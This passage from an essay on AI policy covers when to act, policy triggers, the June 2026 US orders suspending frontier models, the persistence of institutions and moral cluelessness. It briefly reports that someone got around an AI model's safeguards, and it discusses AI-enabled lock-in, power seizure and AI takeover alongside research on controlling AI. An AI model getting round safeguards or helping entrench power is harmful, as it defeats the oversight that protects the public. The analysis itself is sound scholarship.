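Another reason to wait is that more capable AI might solve the problem better than people can now. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, if AI will soon discover drugs much faster, searching for them with today's methods has limited value. But they think people can leave a problem to later AI only if the problem won't arise before AI can help with it, and if there will still be a chance to solve it when that help arrives.

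Attempts to seize power could fail the first test, because whoever succeeded with moderately capable AI would also control the better AI that came later. Similarly, persuasive AI could damage public debate before any AI was good enough to advise on governing such systems.

The second test is harder to apply, because a problem may arise late even though the best time to deal with it is early. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that early rules set precedents. The main treaty on outer space, for example, has lasted almost 60 years with hardly any changes, and countries are now forming norms about autonomous weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that some work, such as negotiating a treaty or training officials, takes years however good the advice is.

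The third reason is that people make fairer agreements before they know who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of having them all. The expected share is the same, but the first fifth is worth far more to a country than the last. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share, so they would have to agree beforehand, and the agreement would help only if something could force the winner to keep it.

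These tests suggest that a state should replace its benefits computers early, because the work takes years. They also suggest that it can set the exact rate of a tax on robots later, when AI may be able to calculate a better one, as long as legislators can change the rate each year.

The decision is difficult because people have to guess whether problems or useful AI will arrive first. Officials also have to be able to use the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best publicly available models. Changing the purchasing and security rules would let AI help sooner. Countries could postpone other problems, for example by agreeing not to send spacecraft to settle other star systems until they have had time to work out fair rules.

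### Triggers and review dates

A trigger, such as the unemployment rates in Anthropic's tiered plan, is a compromise between acting and waiting. In the worked example, a reliable trigger would lower q without making the government act before it has evidence. Triggers can also stop people from getting used to gradual change. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a series of modest advances might never alarm anyone enough to act, so they suggest agreeing beforehand on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion. One possible marker is AI having automated half of machine learning researchers' work.

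The data may arrive too late, however. The committee that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier. Suppose unemployment starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point a month, and a trigger starts payments when the three-month average reaches 10%. The monthly rate reaches 10% in the fifth month and the average in the sixth. If statisticians publish the figure a month later, unemployment is already 12% before the first payment goes out. The same delay would hardly matter if unemployment rose by only a tenth of a point a month, so triggers work worst in sudden crises, when people most need the payments.

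The trigger may also measure the wrong thing. Many proposed rules for AI apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers what regulators should do if new capabilities come from something other than larger initial training runs. They could demand more transparency, look for another bottleneck to regulate, or build up their own expertise. The paper warns that creating a new bottleneck could hold back useful AI and entrench a few large companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that thresholds for individual models go out of date quickly and that governments should regulate the leading companies instead. Amodei's proposal could have the same weakness because it relies on a computing threshold.

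Acting when any one of several indicators signals a crisis reduces the chance of missing a real one but increases the chance of a false alarm. If each of two independent indicators has a 30% chance of missing a real crisis, both will miss it only 9% of the time. But if each also has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19%. That risk may be acceptable for a temporary payment, but much less so for an order to shut down a widely used AI system.

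Politicians may also refuse to honour the plan. A 1997 American law set a formula that automatically cut Medicare's payments to doctors when spending grew too fast. Congress allowed one cut, in 2002, then overrode the formula 17 times before repealing it in 2015. Triggers that pay people are probably easier to honour than triggers that take something away. An emergency benefit might therefore start on time but be very hard to stop. A trigger that halted a company's most profitable AI model would meet the most resistance when the model was most valuable.

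Fixed review dates don't depend on choosing the right indicator, but they don't change when circumstances do. In Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario, a review after three years would begin at about the time wages collapsed. A legislature could require a review every year, or sooner if a trigger is reached. But a date alone does not make legislators reconsider a law seriously, as the renewal of the Patriot Act powers showed.

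### The American measures of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a secret test of how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks, and to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order did not authorise compulsory licensing, but *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights) argues that a workable compulsory system would need a government test for dangerous models. If so, the order made it easier to adopt a compulsory system later.

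On 12 June, ten days into the 60-day period and before the test was ready, the Commerce Department issued the order on foreign nationals that led Anthropic to disable its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether the danger justified the order.

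The legal basis was also improvised. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the export rules a strained fit. The government could in principle have listed the models as controlled items, but in May 2025 the same administration had cancelled the rule containing the category that would have covered them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises officials for acting after the release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds. Because the administration was already on bad terms with Anthropic, it was hard to tell whether safety was the real motive.

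Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports a further restriction on 26 June, when OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models after a review.

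By Collingridge's standard, the June order did well on reversibility, since the government reversed it after 18 days, but badly on making mistakes easy to discover. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Researchers can't tell whether a secret threshold is too strict or too lax.

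The James Madison Institute had argued that voluntary testing was enough, and that any power to block models would become a political tool. The doubts about the government's motives on 12 June support the worry about political use. But officials blocked the models without a law written for the purpose. A published threshold and a right of appeal would at least have limited how they did it. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe models if a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

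### Signs that a window is closing

The most direct sign that an institution is becoming dependent on AI is that going back to working without it becomes slower and more expensive. A tax office could estimate each year how long it would need to collect taxes without its AI systems. If the estimate rose from two weeks to six months, the office would be losing the ability to reverse its decision to use them, even if they were working perfectly.

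Some signs that a technology will be hard to change appear before anyone adopts it. Genus and Stirling list the features that Collingridge associated with inflexible projects: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A large data centre with its own power station has all of them, while a monthly subscription to an AI model has almost none. Genus and Stirling also report Collingridge's view that competition can narrow the options, because rivals all try to perfect the same technology instead of exploring others. It would be a bad sign if every ministry's plans assumed the same two AI suppliers.

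Political agreement gets harder as people work out who will gain from AI. If companies start to support or oppose a tax on very large profits according to how much they expect to pay, the time for an easy agreement is probably ending.

Public alarm can also create an opportunity to act, and Amodei thinks it has made policymakers unusually willing to do so. Such opportunities may not last. In 1962, soon after the thalidomide scandal, Congress required drug companies to prove that their products worked. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the industry since 1959, so a bill was already available. If public interest in AI faded before anyone had drafted a law, the next opportunity might not come until another disaster.

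Slow projects may have to start while conditions still look normal. The latest safe starting date is the expected date of disruption minus the time the work takes. If a state needs three years to replace its benefits computers and wants to be ready for mass claims at the start of 2030, it has to begin by January 2027, even if unemployment is still only 4%.

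## Whether institutional changes last and keep their direction

Anyone who hopes to improve the long run needs changes that last and stay beneficial. A state that replaces the computers in its benefits system by 2030 will probably replace them again by 2060. A constitutional right to an income could last for centuries, or a later government could abolish it within ten years. It could also last but become harmful, for example if the constitution fixed the payment at a level the country could no longer afford.

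### How early choices become hard to reverse

Path dependence means that the outcome of a process depends on its early events, including accidental ones. A standard example is an urn with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that can be anywhere between 0% and 100%. The first draw moves the expected final share by about 17 percentage points. If the colours are almost evenly split before the hundredth draw, that draw moves it by only about half a point.

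Institutions can develop in a similar way when people who adapt to a rule gain a reason to keep it. During the Second World War, the American government limited wages but let employers offer health insurance, so firms used insurance to compete for workers. Tax breaks helped the practice spread, and unions, insurers and hospitals built their operations around it. About half of Americans still get their insurance through their own job or a relative's. This works fairly well for people with secure jobs, but if AI caused mass unemployment, many people would lose their insurance along with their wages.

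The economist Paul David made path dependence famous in 1985 with the example of the QWERTY keyboard. He argued that QWERTY survived because typists had learned it and firms bought machines to suit them. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that there was little good evidence that any rival layout was better. An arrangement can also last because it works well enough, so its long survival does not prove that an early accident decided the outcome.

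### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) assesses an event's long-run value by three factors. Significance is the average value per year that the resulting state of affairs adds. Persistence is how long that state of affairs lasts. Contingency is the share of that time for which it would not have existed anyway. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, express this as a formula. Let T be the total duration, ΔT the extra time that the event causes and ΔV the extra value. Then

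ΔV = (ΔV/ΔT) × T × (ΔT/T),

where the three terms are significance, persistence and contingency.

Suppose a campaigner had persuaded an American state in 1905 to adopt a law compensating workers for industrial accidents, and the law had lasted until 2005. Most states had such laws by about 1915, so this one would probably have adopted one by then anyway. The law's persistence is 100 years, but its contingency is only 10%, because only the first ten years depended on the campaigner. Those ten years of compensation would have been a large benefit to injured workers, but the campaigner would have made no difference to the law in 1950.

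MacAskill and colleagues warn against multiplying separate averages of the three factors. For example, a reform might have an even chance of being popular. If it is popular, it lasts 100 years but would have happened anyway. If it is unpopular, it lasts ten years and would not have happened otherwise. On average, the reform adds five years. But multiplying its average persistence (55 years) by its average contingency (50%) gives 27.5 years. This mistake is easy to make because the reforms that last longest may often be those that someone else would soon have introduced.

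An institutional change can also become harmful over time. If a reform does two units of good a year for 20 years, then one unit of harm a year for 60, almost everyone would call it a success after the first 20 years, even though it does more harm than good overall.

### Forced labour in Peru

Economists have compared places with different histories to try to measure how long the effects of institutions last. *Historical Development* (Nunn, 2022) surveys two decades of this work and concludes that culture and formal institutions are both key to explaining why the effects persist.

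One of the best-known studies is *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010). Under the mita, which lasted from 1573 to 1812, the Spanish government made more than 200 indigenous communities send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. The mita applied on only one side of a boundary. Dell studied a stretch of that boundary in southern Peru where altitude and ethnic make-up were similar on both sides. Records from just before 1573 also showed no difference in local tax rates between the two sides.

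In 2001, almost 190 years after the mita ended, households in the former mita districts consumed about 25% less than those just outside. In a separate survey of schoolchildren's heights, stunted growth was about six percentage points more common in the former mita districts.

Dell traces the difference partly to land ownership. The colonial government restricted large private estates in mita districts to protect its supply of miners, and promoted communal land. After independence, Peru abolished communal ownership without giving peasants titles they could enforce, and others seized much of their land. Outside the mita area, estate owners had secure property and enough political influence to get roads built. The government broke up the estates in the 1970s, but small farmers still use the roads to reach markets.

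The restriction on big landowners left peasants more exposed once the law changed, even though it might sound like a protection for them. The estates exploited their workers but left behind useful roads. Even someone in 1600 who knew that both arrangements would have effects 400 years later could easily have guessed wrong about which would leave people better off.

### Whether the patterns are real

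The economist Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many of these studies greatly overstate their statistical certainty. Neighbouring places resemble each other in income, climate and much else, so 250 towns do not provide 250 independent pieces of evidence. A later paper with the same title (Conley and Kelly 2024) illustrates this with two invented, unrelated variables that each vary gradually across a map. With 250 towns, a common test finds a statistically significant relationship between them 38% of the time, when it should find one about 5% of the time. In that simulation, 250 towns give about as much information about an average as 12 independent ones would.

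They then re-examined one main result from each of 30 published studies. After they allowed for broad geographical trends and the similarity of neighbours, only two results were significant at the usual 5% level, and two more at 10%. For Dell's study, adding a simple control for latitude and longitude raised the p-value from 0.001 to 0.321, which means that a pattern at least that strong would turn up by chance about a third of the time if the mita had no lasting effect. In two thirds of the studies, the effect also ran in the opposite direction in at least one part of the area studied.

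Conley and Kelly write that the lasting effects may be as large as their supporters believe, but "we just cannot tell" from the existing data. Dell had already acknowledged that the household survey was too small to support very flexible geographical controls. The height data cover about four times as many districts, and Conley and Kelly tested only one result per paper. The evidence about how Peru's land laws developed also does not depend on the disputed test, but it cannot show how much poorer those laws made people.

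In *Persistence*, Voth (2020) questioned the earlier criticisms and concluded that persistence is real, but accepted that some studies are hard to believe. One relates a region's technology in 1000 BC to its income today, although in many places the present population descends from people who lived elsewhere. Studies that follow people instead of places find stronger links, which suggests that parents pass on useful habits. Across countries, income per person in 1500 explains about 20% of the variation in income per person in 1998. That is a lot after five centuries, but most of the variation remains unexplained, and countries such as South Korea have gone from poor to rich in two generations.

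Researchers still disagree about individual cases. Nico Voigtländer and Voth found in 2012 that German towns that attacked their Jewish residents during the Black Death were also more antisemitic in the 1920s and 1930s. Joseph Francis recoded the sources with AI language models and called the finding fragile. Voigtländer and Voth reply in *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis* (2026) that most of their results stay significant even with Francis's data. The statistical problem is less controversial. Müller and Watson found it independently in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression* (2024). *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026) describes software that Voth helped write to correct for it.

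These studies would be an uncertain guide to AI policy even if all of them were right. Researchers tend to study institutions that they already suspect of having lasting effects, so we can't tell from the results how many others had no lasting effects. The Spanish Empire also enforced the mita for more than two centuries. Voigtländer and Voth's original study found weaker persistence in cities with a lot of trade or immigration. If AI makes people change jobs, move and encounter new ideas more often, the effects of old institutions may fade faster than they used to.

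### The printing press

Johannes Gutenberg developed his printing press in Mainz around 1450, and early printers spread out from there. Cities closer to Mainz tended to get presses sooner, so economists have used distance from Mainz to help estimate the effects of printing. Jeremiah Dittmar reported in 2011 that cities with a press by 1500 had not been growing unusually fast before, but grew much faster than similar cities afterwards. He estimated that printing accounted for between 18% and 80% of European city growth from 1500 to 1600. Jared Rubin found in 2014 that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Distance from Mainz is a geographical trend, so Kelly's criticism is relevant here too.

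Printing had very different effects at different times. Magdeburg had a press by the 1480s, adopted Lutheranism in 1524 and became a centre of Protestant publishing. In 1631, during the Thirty Years' War, Catholic troops burned the city and killed about 20,000 people. Printed pamphlets had helped divide Germany into hostile religious camps, though the war had many other causes. By the eighteenth century, printing was also spreading scientific results and arguments for religious toleration.

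An observer in 1520 might have praised the printing press for making Bibles cheap, while a survivor of the sack of Magdeburg in 1631 might have wished it had never been invented. Most people today think it did far more good than harm. AI tools that help citizens argue and organise could also make politics worse for decades before making it better, and the later benefits would be little comfort to people who lived only through the worse period.

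### Events that cancel an effect

Later events can also stop a change from making any difference. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2022) calls these "exogenous nullifying events". Suppose campaigners save an independent constitutional court, but a coup abolishes it 40 years later. Or suppose they fail, but a peaceful revolution later creates a similar court. After either event, the country has the same institutions whether or not the campaigners succeeded.

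If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

| Rate of cancelling events | After 20 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 37% | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 1% a year | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% a year | 98% | 90% | 61% |

At a rate of 1% a year, a change that does the same amount of good each year is worth about 100 years of benefit in total, 99% of it within 461 years. At a rate of 0.1%, the change is worth ten times as much.

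Tarsney designed the model for the very distant future. The paper's main example is a $1 million grant to reduce the risk of human extinction, with effects measured from 1,000 years ahead. If humanity stays on Earth, and under deliberately cautious assumptions, the grant beats spending on public health only if cancelling events happen less often than about once every 80 million years. Under more generous assumptions, the grant still wins if they happen as often as once every 170 years. Tarsney notes that the model could also cover improvements to political institutions or moral values.

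National constitutions written since 1789 have lasted about 19 years on average, according to a 2009 study by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton. As a rough guide for institutions, this suggests an r of about 5%. That is probably too high for many reforms, because new constitutions often keep parts of the old ones.

A single rate also obscures the fact that some institutions last much longer than others. Suppose half of all reforms have a 5% chance each year of ceasing to make a difference, and the other half have a 0.1% chance. After 100 years, about 46% would still make a difference, but applying the average rate of 2.55% to all of them would predict only 8%. A reformer who cannot tell which kind a reform is should therefore expect more long-run influence than the average rate suggests, though nearly all of it comes from the durable half.

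In Tarsney's model, an effect can end but not reverse. If it could instead switch between good and equally harmful, with a 1% chance of switching each year, an effect that started out good would have about a 57% chance of being good after 100 years. Its expected benefit in that year would be only about 14% of what it was at the start. The expected benefit falls because the effect's direction becomes harder to predict, while its size stays the same.

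### How AI could make institutions last

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that advanced AI could make institutions far more durable than any in history. The paper assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.

Much of what has brought governments down in the past might not threaten a world government that used advanced AI. It would have no foreign enemies like those that ended Hitler's planned "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Leaders die and their successors change course, but AI systems need not age. An AI army that reliably followed its instructions would not join a revolt, as some soldiers did in Petrograd in 1917. New technologies also favour new values, as farming favoured hierarchy, but a government with overwhelming power could prevent rivals from using new inventions against it.

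A lasting institution also needs to preserve its original purpose. Written rules leave gaps that their writers may not be around to fill. The Bible, for example, doesn't mention gene editing. An institution could instead store an AI that had learned its founders' views in detail, and consult it about each new case. Keeping several copies, and going with the majority wherever they differ, would protect the information. If three copies each have an independent 1% chance of an error in the same place, the majority will be wrong there about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, that falls to about 0.001%.

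Copying does not help if every copy has the same flaw, or if the AI's values shift as it learns. For important decisions, Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an unaltered copy of the original AI and telling it only what it needs to know. Several copies, each given slightly different information, could vote. A very cautious institution could ban philosophical inquiry that might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

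"AGI and Lock-in" argues that advanced AI would make it possible for an institution to preserve its values for a very long time, but leaves open how likely this is. It claims with fair confidence that such an institution could store its values and fend off rivals, but with less confidence that AI would keep the intended values, since nobody has solved alignment. It is also uncertain how much the ageing of rulers matters. The paper cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing the average dictator would have ruled only about four years longer. The biggest obstacle may be political, because rival powers would first have to agree on what to preserve. They might agree if they could jointly design an AI that both sides trusted to enforce a compromise.

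Lock-in could also happen gradually. A group in power could use AI to secure its position for a few decades, then use that time to secure it for centuries. People looking back might not be able to tell when the situation became irreversible.

AI may well make institutions less stable before it makes them more so. Suppose events that cancel a change's effects happen at a rate of 5% a year for 15 turbulent years, and AI then cuts the rate to 0.01% a year. About 47% of changes would still make a difference after 15 years, and 45% would after 500 years. If the rate were a steady 1% a year instead, less than 1% of changes would still make a difference after 500 years. On these assumptions, whether a reform survives the next 15 years matters much more than how well it is built to last for centuries.

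### Good changes and mistakes

The longer an institutional change lasts, the more good or harm it does. Suppose a new rule has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good a year and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. The table compares the results if the rule lasts 100 years, the average at a cancelling rate of 1% a year, or 10,000 years, the average at 0.01%.

| How long the rule lasts | Expected value | Value if the rule is bad |
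|---|---|---|
| 100 years, good or bad | 20 | −100 |
| 100 years if good, 10 if bad | 56 | −10 |
| 10,000 years, good or bad | 2,000 | −10,000 |
| 10,000 years if good, 10 if bad | 5,996 | −10 |

Making the rule permanent at once has a high expected value but a 40% chance of causing 10,000 years of harm. Testing it for ten years and making it permanent only if it works has about three times the expected value, assuming that ten years is long enough to discover a mistake and that people can still repeal the rule.

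Constitutions have already protected both good and bad rules in this way. The United States Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and prohibited amendments to that clause until then. The clause held for the full 20 years, and Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. Germany's 1949 constitution similarly protects human dignity and democracy from amendment, with no expiry date. Most people would approve of the German clause and condemn the American one, but both countries' drafters were sure enough of their judgement to bind their successors.

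Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a good institution might change only through a few accepted sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This would protect people's ability to correct mistakes without settling the answers in advance. It would still require some permanent decisions, such as who may vote and whether a majority may abolish elections. Even a rule that every adult human has one vote could turn out to be a mistake if AI systems one day deserve votes.

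### Evidence of fading or lasting effects

Close votes provide some of the best evidence on whether ordinary laws last, because a proposal that wins 50.5% of the vote is usually much like one that gets 49.5%. In *Persistence in Policy*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tracks more than 800 policies that American states have put to close referendums since 1900. Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a referendum makes a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later. The estimate accounts for both whether winning proposals stayed in force and whether losing ones became law later anyway, as many did.

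How the effect changes over time is as informative as its size. If the difference shrank by a constant 1% a year, it would fall from 82 points after 20 years to 37 after 100. If it instead dropped quickly and then stayed near 40 points, that would mean some policies fade early while others become very durable. There are fewer cases to study at 100 years than at 20, so the later estimates are less certain. The study also measured whether laws remained in force, which is easier than finding out whether they still did any good.

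To learn whether a change's effects keep their direction, researchers would need to measure how it affects people's lives at several dates. A government that introduced a guaranteed income could choose the first regions by lottery and record health, earnings and voting every five years, even after the other regions had joined. It could also publish its predictions for each date. Benefits that kept shrinking towards zero would suggest that the effect was fading. If the benefits turned into losses in some regions, researchers could look for the cause while people could still change the policy.

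AI companies could provide evidence about lock-in much sooner. They replace their leading models within months, so they could check how much of an old model's behaviour carries over to the new one when nobody has tried to preserve it. Researchers could also give groups of AI agents a fixed set of aims, run them for months, and measure how far their decisions drift from those aims. If the drift grew steadily despite resets and majority votes, AI institutions would probably be less durable than Finnveden and colleagues expect. If it stayed close to zero even when the agents faced unfamiliar problems, the case for lock-in would be much stronger.

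## Whether ignorance of distant effects undermines the reasons to act

Someone who set up a lasting institution would still not know most of its eventual effects. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that the same is true of nearly everything people do, because an act's unforeseeable effects are usually much larger than its foreseeable ones.

### The bandit's whim

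Shiller quotes one of Lenman's examples in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Around 100 BC, a bandit named Richard raids a village in southern Germany and kills everyone except a pregnant woman, whom he spares on a whim. In the example, she is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Hitler would never have been born if Richard had killed her too.

Small acts can have large effects too. If a driver stops to let someone cross the road, the people in the cars behind get home a few seconds later. That can change which child a couple conceives, and this child will do thousands of things that the child they would otherwise have had would not have done. Over the centuries, more and more people owe their existence to the driver's decision.

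Lenman used our ignorance of distant effects to attack consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* lay out his argument. If only total consequences matter, it is almost impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, because nobody knows its effects over the coming millennia. But people can tell that he did, so consequentialism must be false. The argument does not undermine other reasons for action, such as keeping promises. Still, almost any moral theory gives consequences some weight, and people who want to improve the distant future usually give them a great deal.

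Shiller doubts that the effects of ordinary acts are so large. If many events are a matter of chance, Richard's choice only shifted the odds of what came later, and someone like Hitler might have been about as likely either way. Similarly, putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck doesn't make it more likely to be on top after a fair shuffle. This reply is more convincing for whims than for constitutions, which people write to push events in a particular direction.

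Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, raises a more basic objection. There may be no fact about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, because the outcome would have depended on countless chance events. One possible solution is to judge acts by the probabilities of their consequences.

### Unknown effects that make no difference to the choice

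The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves takes that approach in *Cluelessness* (2016). She accepts that unknown effects neither fade nor cancel out. Suppose an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. On average, their total will be about 80 units from zero. If the act also does one unit of foreseeable good, the chance that it turns out better than not acting is only about 50.4%.

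The foreseeable good can still settle the choice, because the unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and so leave the act's expected value at one unit. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but leaving her on the pavement could just as plausibly do so.

Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, under which possibilities are equally likely when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can give contradictory answers. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour could put the chance of red at 50%, because the book is either red or not, or at 10%, because it could be any of ten colours. Greaves replies that the principle needs limits but that nobody can do without it entirely, since doctors rely on some version of it when they learn from medical trials.

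### Reasons on both sides

Greaves thinks a different kind of case, which she calls complex cluelessness, is much harder. In these cases, there are some reasons to expect one option's unforeseeable effects to be substantially better than another's, other reasons to expect them to be substantially worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

A public wealth fund fits this description. Its dividends to every citizen might keep people independent of employers and officials, and so strengthen democracy for generations. The fund might also put much of the economy under the control of whoever governs, which could keep an autocrat's successors in power for just as long. These possible effects involve different mechanisms, so they don't cancel out by symmetry.

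Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than Greaves believes. Greaves points out that decisions about going to war, raising taxes for schools or accepting a job all have the complex structure, yet most people make them without feeling paralysed. The worry may be excessive, or something else may explain why people aren't paralysed. It may also matter that people usually judge a tax rise by its effects over a decade or two, about which they have some experience, and would probably feel lost if they had to judge its effects on the year 3000.

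### Probabilities that are ranges

If the evidence is thin and conflicting, a single probability such as 62% may be more precise than the evidence justifies. Some philosophers therefore represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability assignments, each reasonable given the evidence. These are called imprecise probabilities.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, combines sets of probability assignments with a rule called maximality. Under this rule, a person should prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected value under every assignment in the set. Mogensen applies the rule to two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on each special experience for a seriously ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets and, by a 2018 estimate, could save a young child's life for about $4,500.

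The choice is easy if only the children's lives count, but saving them also affects the size of the population. Studies disagree about whether the population grows or shrinks as a result, because parents tend to have fewer children when more of them survive. A larger population might produce more inventions or do more damage to nature, and either could slightly change the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites a conservative estimate by Nick Bostrom that implies about ten million billion future lives. If so, raising the risk of extinction by one in a quadrillion would mean ten fewer lives in expectation, which is more than the donation saved.

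If even one reasonable assignment favours Make-A-Wish, maximality does not require a donor to prefer the bed nets. Mogensen expects similar results for other charities that help the world's poor. He also doubts that projects aimed directly at the distant future would avoid the problem, because there is so little evidence that they work.

In the 2021 journal article, Mogensen does not claim to have proved that the reasonable assignments vary so widely, and says the argument rests largely on intuition. Mogensen is even inclined to believe the usual ranking of charities is correct, but knows of no decision theory that supports it without understating the uncertainty.

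### A fund worth between −40 and +90

A simple model shows what this means for the wealth fund. Suppose that in the long run the fund either strengthens people's influence, which is worth 100, or helps to concentrate power, which is worth −100. Having no fund counts as 0. If p is the probability of the good outcome, then

expected value = 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100.

If reasonable values of p range from 30% to 95%, the expected value ranges from −40 to +90. Under maximality, the fund is neither better nor worse than having no fund.

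That does not make them equally good. If they were, a small improvement to the fund would make it the better option. But an improvement worth one unit only moves the range to between −39 and +91, so the two options still can't be ranked.

Maximality can permit someone making several decisions to miss a guaranteed gain. Mogensen discusses this problem, which comes from the philosopher Adam Elga and can arise with any uncertain event. For example, one bet pays $15 if tomorrow is dry and loses $10 if it rains, and another does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if the chance of rain could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, each bet alone has an expected value between −$5 and $10, so maximality permits someone to refuse one and then the other.

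A more cautious rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. That rules out the fund, whose worst expected value is −40. Mogensen thinks such pessimism may be rationally permitted but surely isn't rationally required.

### Choosing one probability anyway

The most direct reply is to settle on a best estimate and act on it. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, defends precise estimates and explains cluelessness as their fragility, which means new information could easily change them. A fragile estimate can still be the best one available. If the government takes the middle of the range, p = 62.5%, as its best estimate for the fund, the expected value is 25, so it should go ahead.

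However, the middle depends on choices that nobody can justify very well. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging the probabilities gives a probability of about 74% and an expected value of 48. If someone made a respectable case that p could be as low as 0%, the midpoint of the expected values would fall to −5 and the advice would reverse. Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that people should sometimes suspend judgement instead. A government that suspends judgement still has to either build the fund or not, but having to choose does not show that the long-run consequences favour either option.

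Magnus Vinding proposes a compromise in which one option can be better than another to some degree. His essay was an entry in the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), an August competition that invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The fund scores 25/65, or about 0.38, against no fund. A score above 1 would mean that the ranges did not overlap.

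This avoids the abrupt change under maximality when a single assignment disagrees with all the others. But the score still depends on where the range ends. If the lower end were −80 instead of −40, the score would fall to 0.06. Aldred (2026), in *Results*, quotes a judge who considers the edges of such ranges "hopelessly fuzzy".

The competition drew 76 essays. The judges gave prizes to several but withheld the largest, of up to $50,000, because no essay had significantly changed their minds. This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because two of the judges, Mogensen and DiGiovanni, had helped to develop it.

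### Actions that help in most scenarios

Another reply is to look for actions that do well under many assumptions. Combining measures can achieve this, as combining the two bets did. Suppose the government adds strict legal limits on its own use of the fund. The limits increase the fund's value by 90 if it would otherwise have helped to concentrate power, but reduce it by 20, through lost flexibility, if it would not.

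| Option | Expected value if p = 30% | Expected value if p = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| No fund | 0 | 0 |
| Fund alone | −40 | 90 |
| Fund with legal limits | 17 | 75.5 |

The fund with limits is better than no fund at every reasonable value of p, so even someone who follows maximality should prefer it. Ignorance of the long run therefore does not rule out every comparison, and it gives designers a reason to insure against the worst outcome.

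The result depends on the model including everything important. If overlooked effects could add or subtract another 20, the range would run from −3 to 95.5, and we could no longer rank the package above having no fund. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, thinks overlooked effects are the main problem. People have not thought of many possibilities that matter, and those they have thought of may be a biased sample. For example, someone who enjoys designing reforms may notice more of their benefits than their dangers.

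DiGiovanni asks two questions about any action that seems robust: whether its goal is good overall, and whether the action would achieve that goal without doing more harm elsewhere. For example, research on controlling AI systems is meant to prevent them from taking over. In DiGiovanni's illustration, it could lower the probability of a permanent AI takeover by two percentage points, or it could raise it by one, for instance by making AI companies complacent. The numbers are deliberately invented, because DiGiovanni thinks nobody has grounds for more precise ones.

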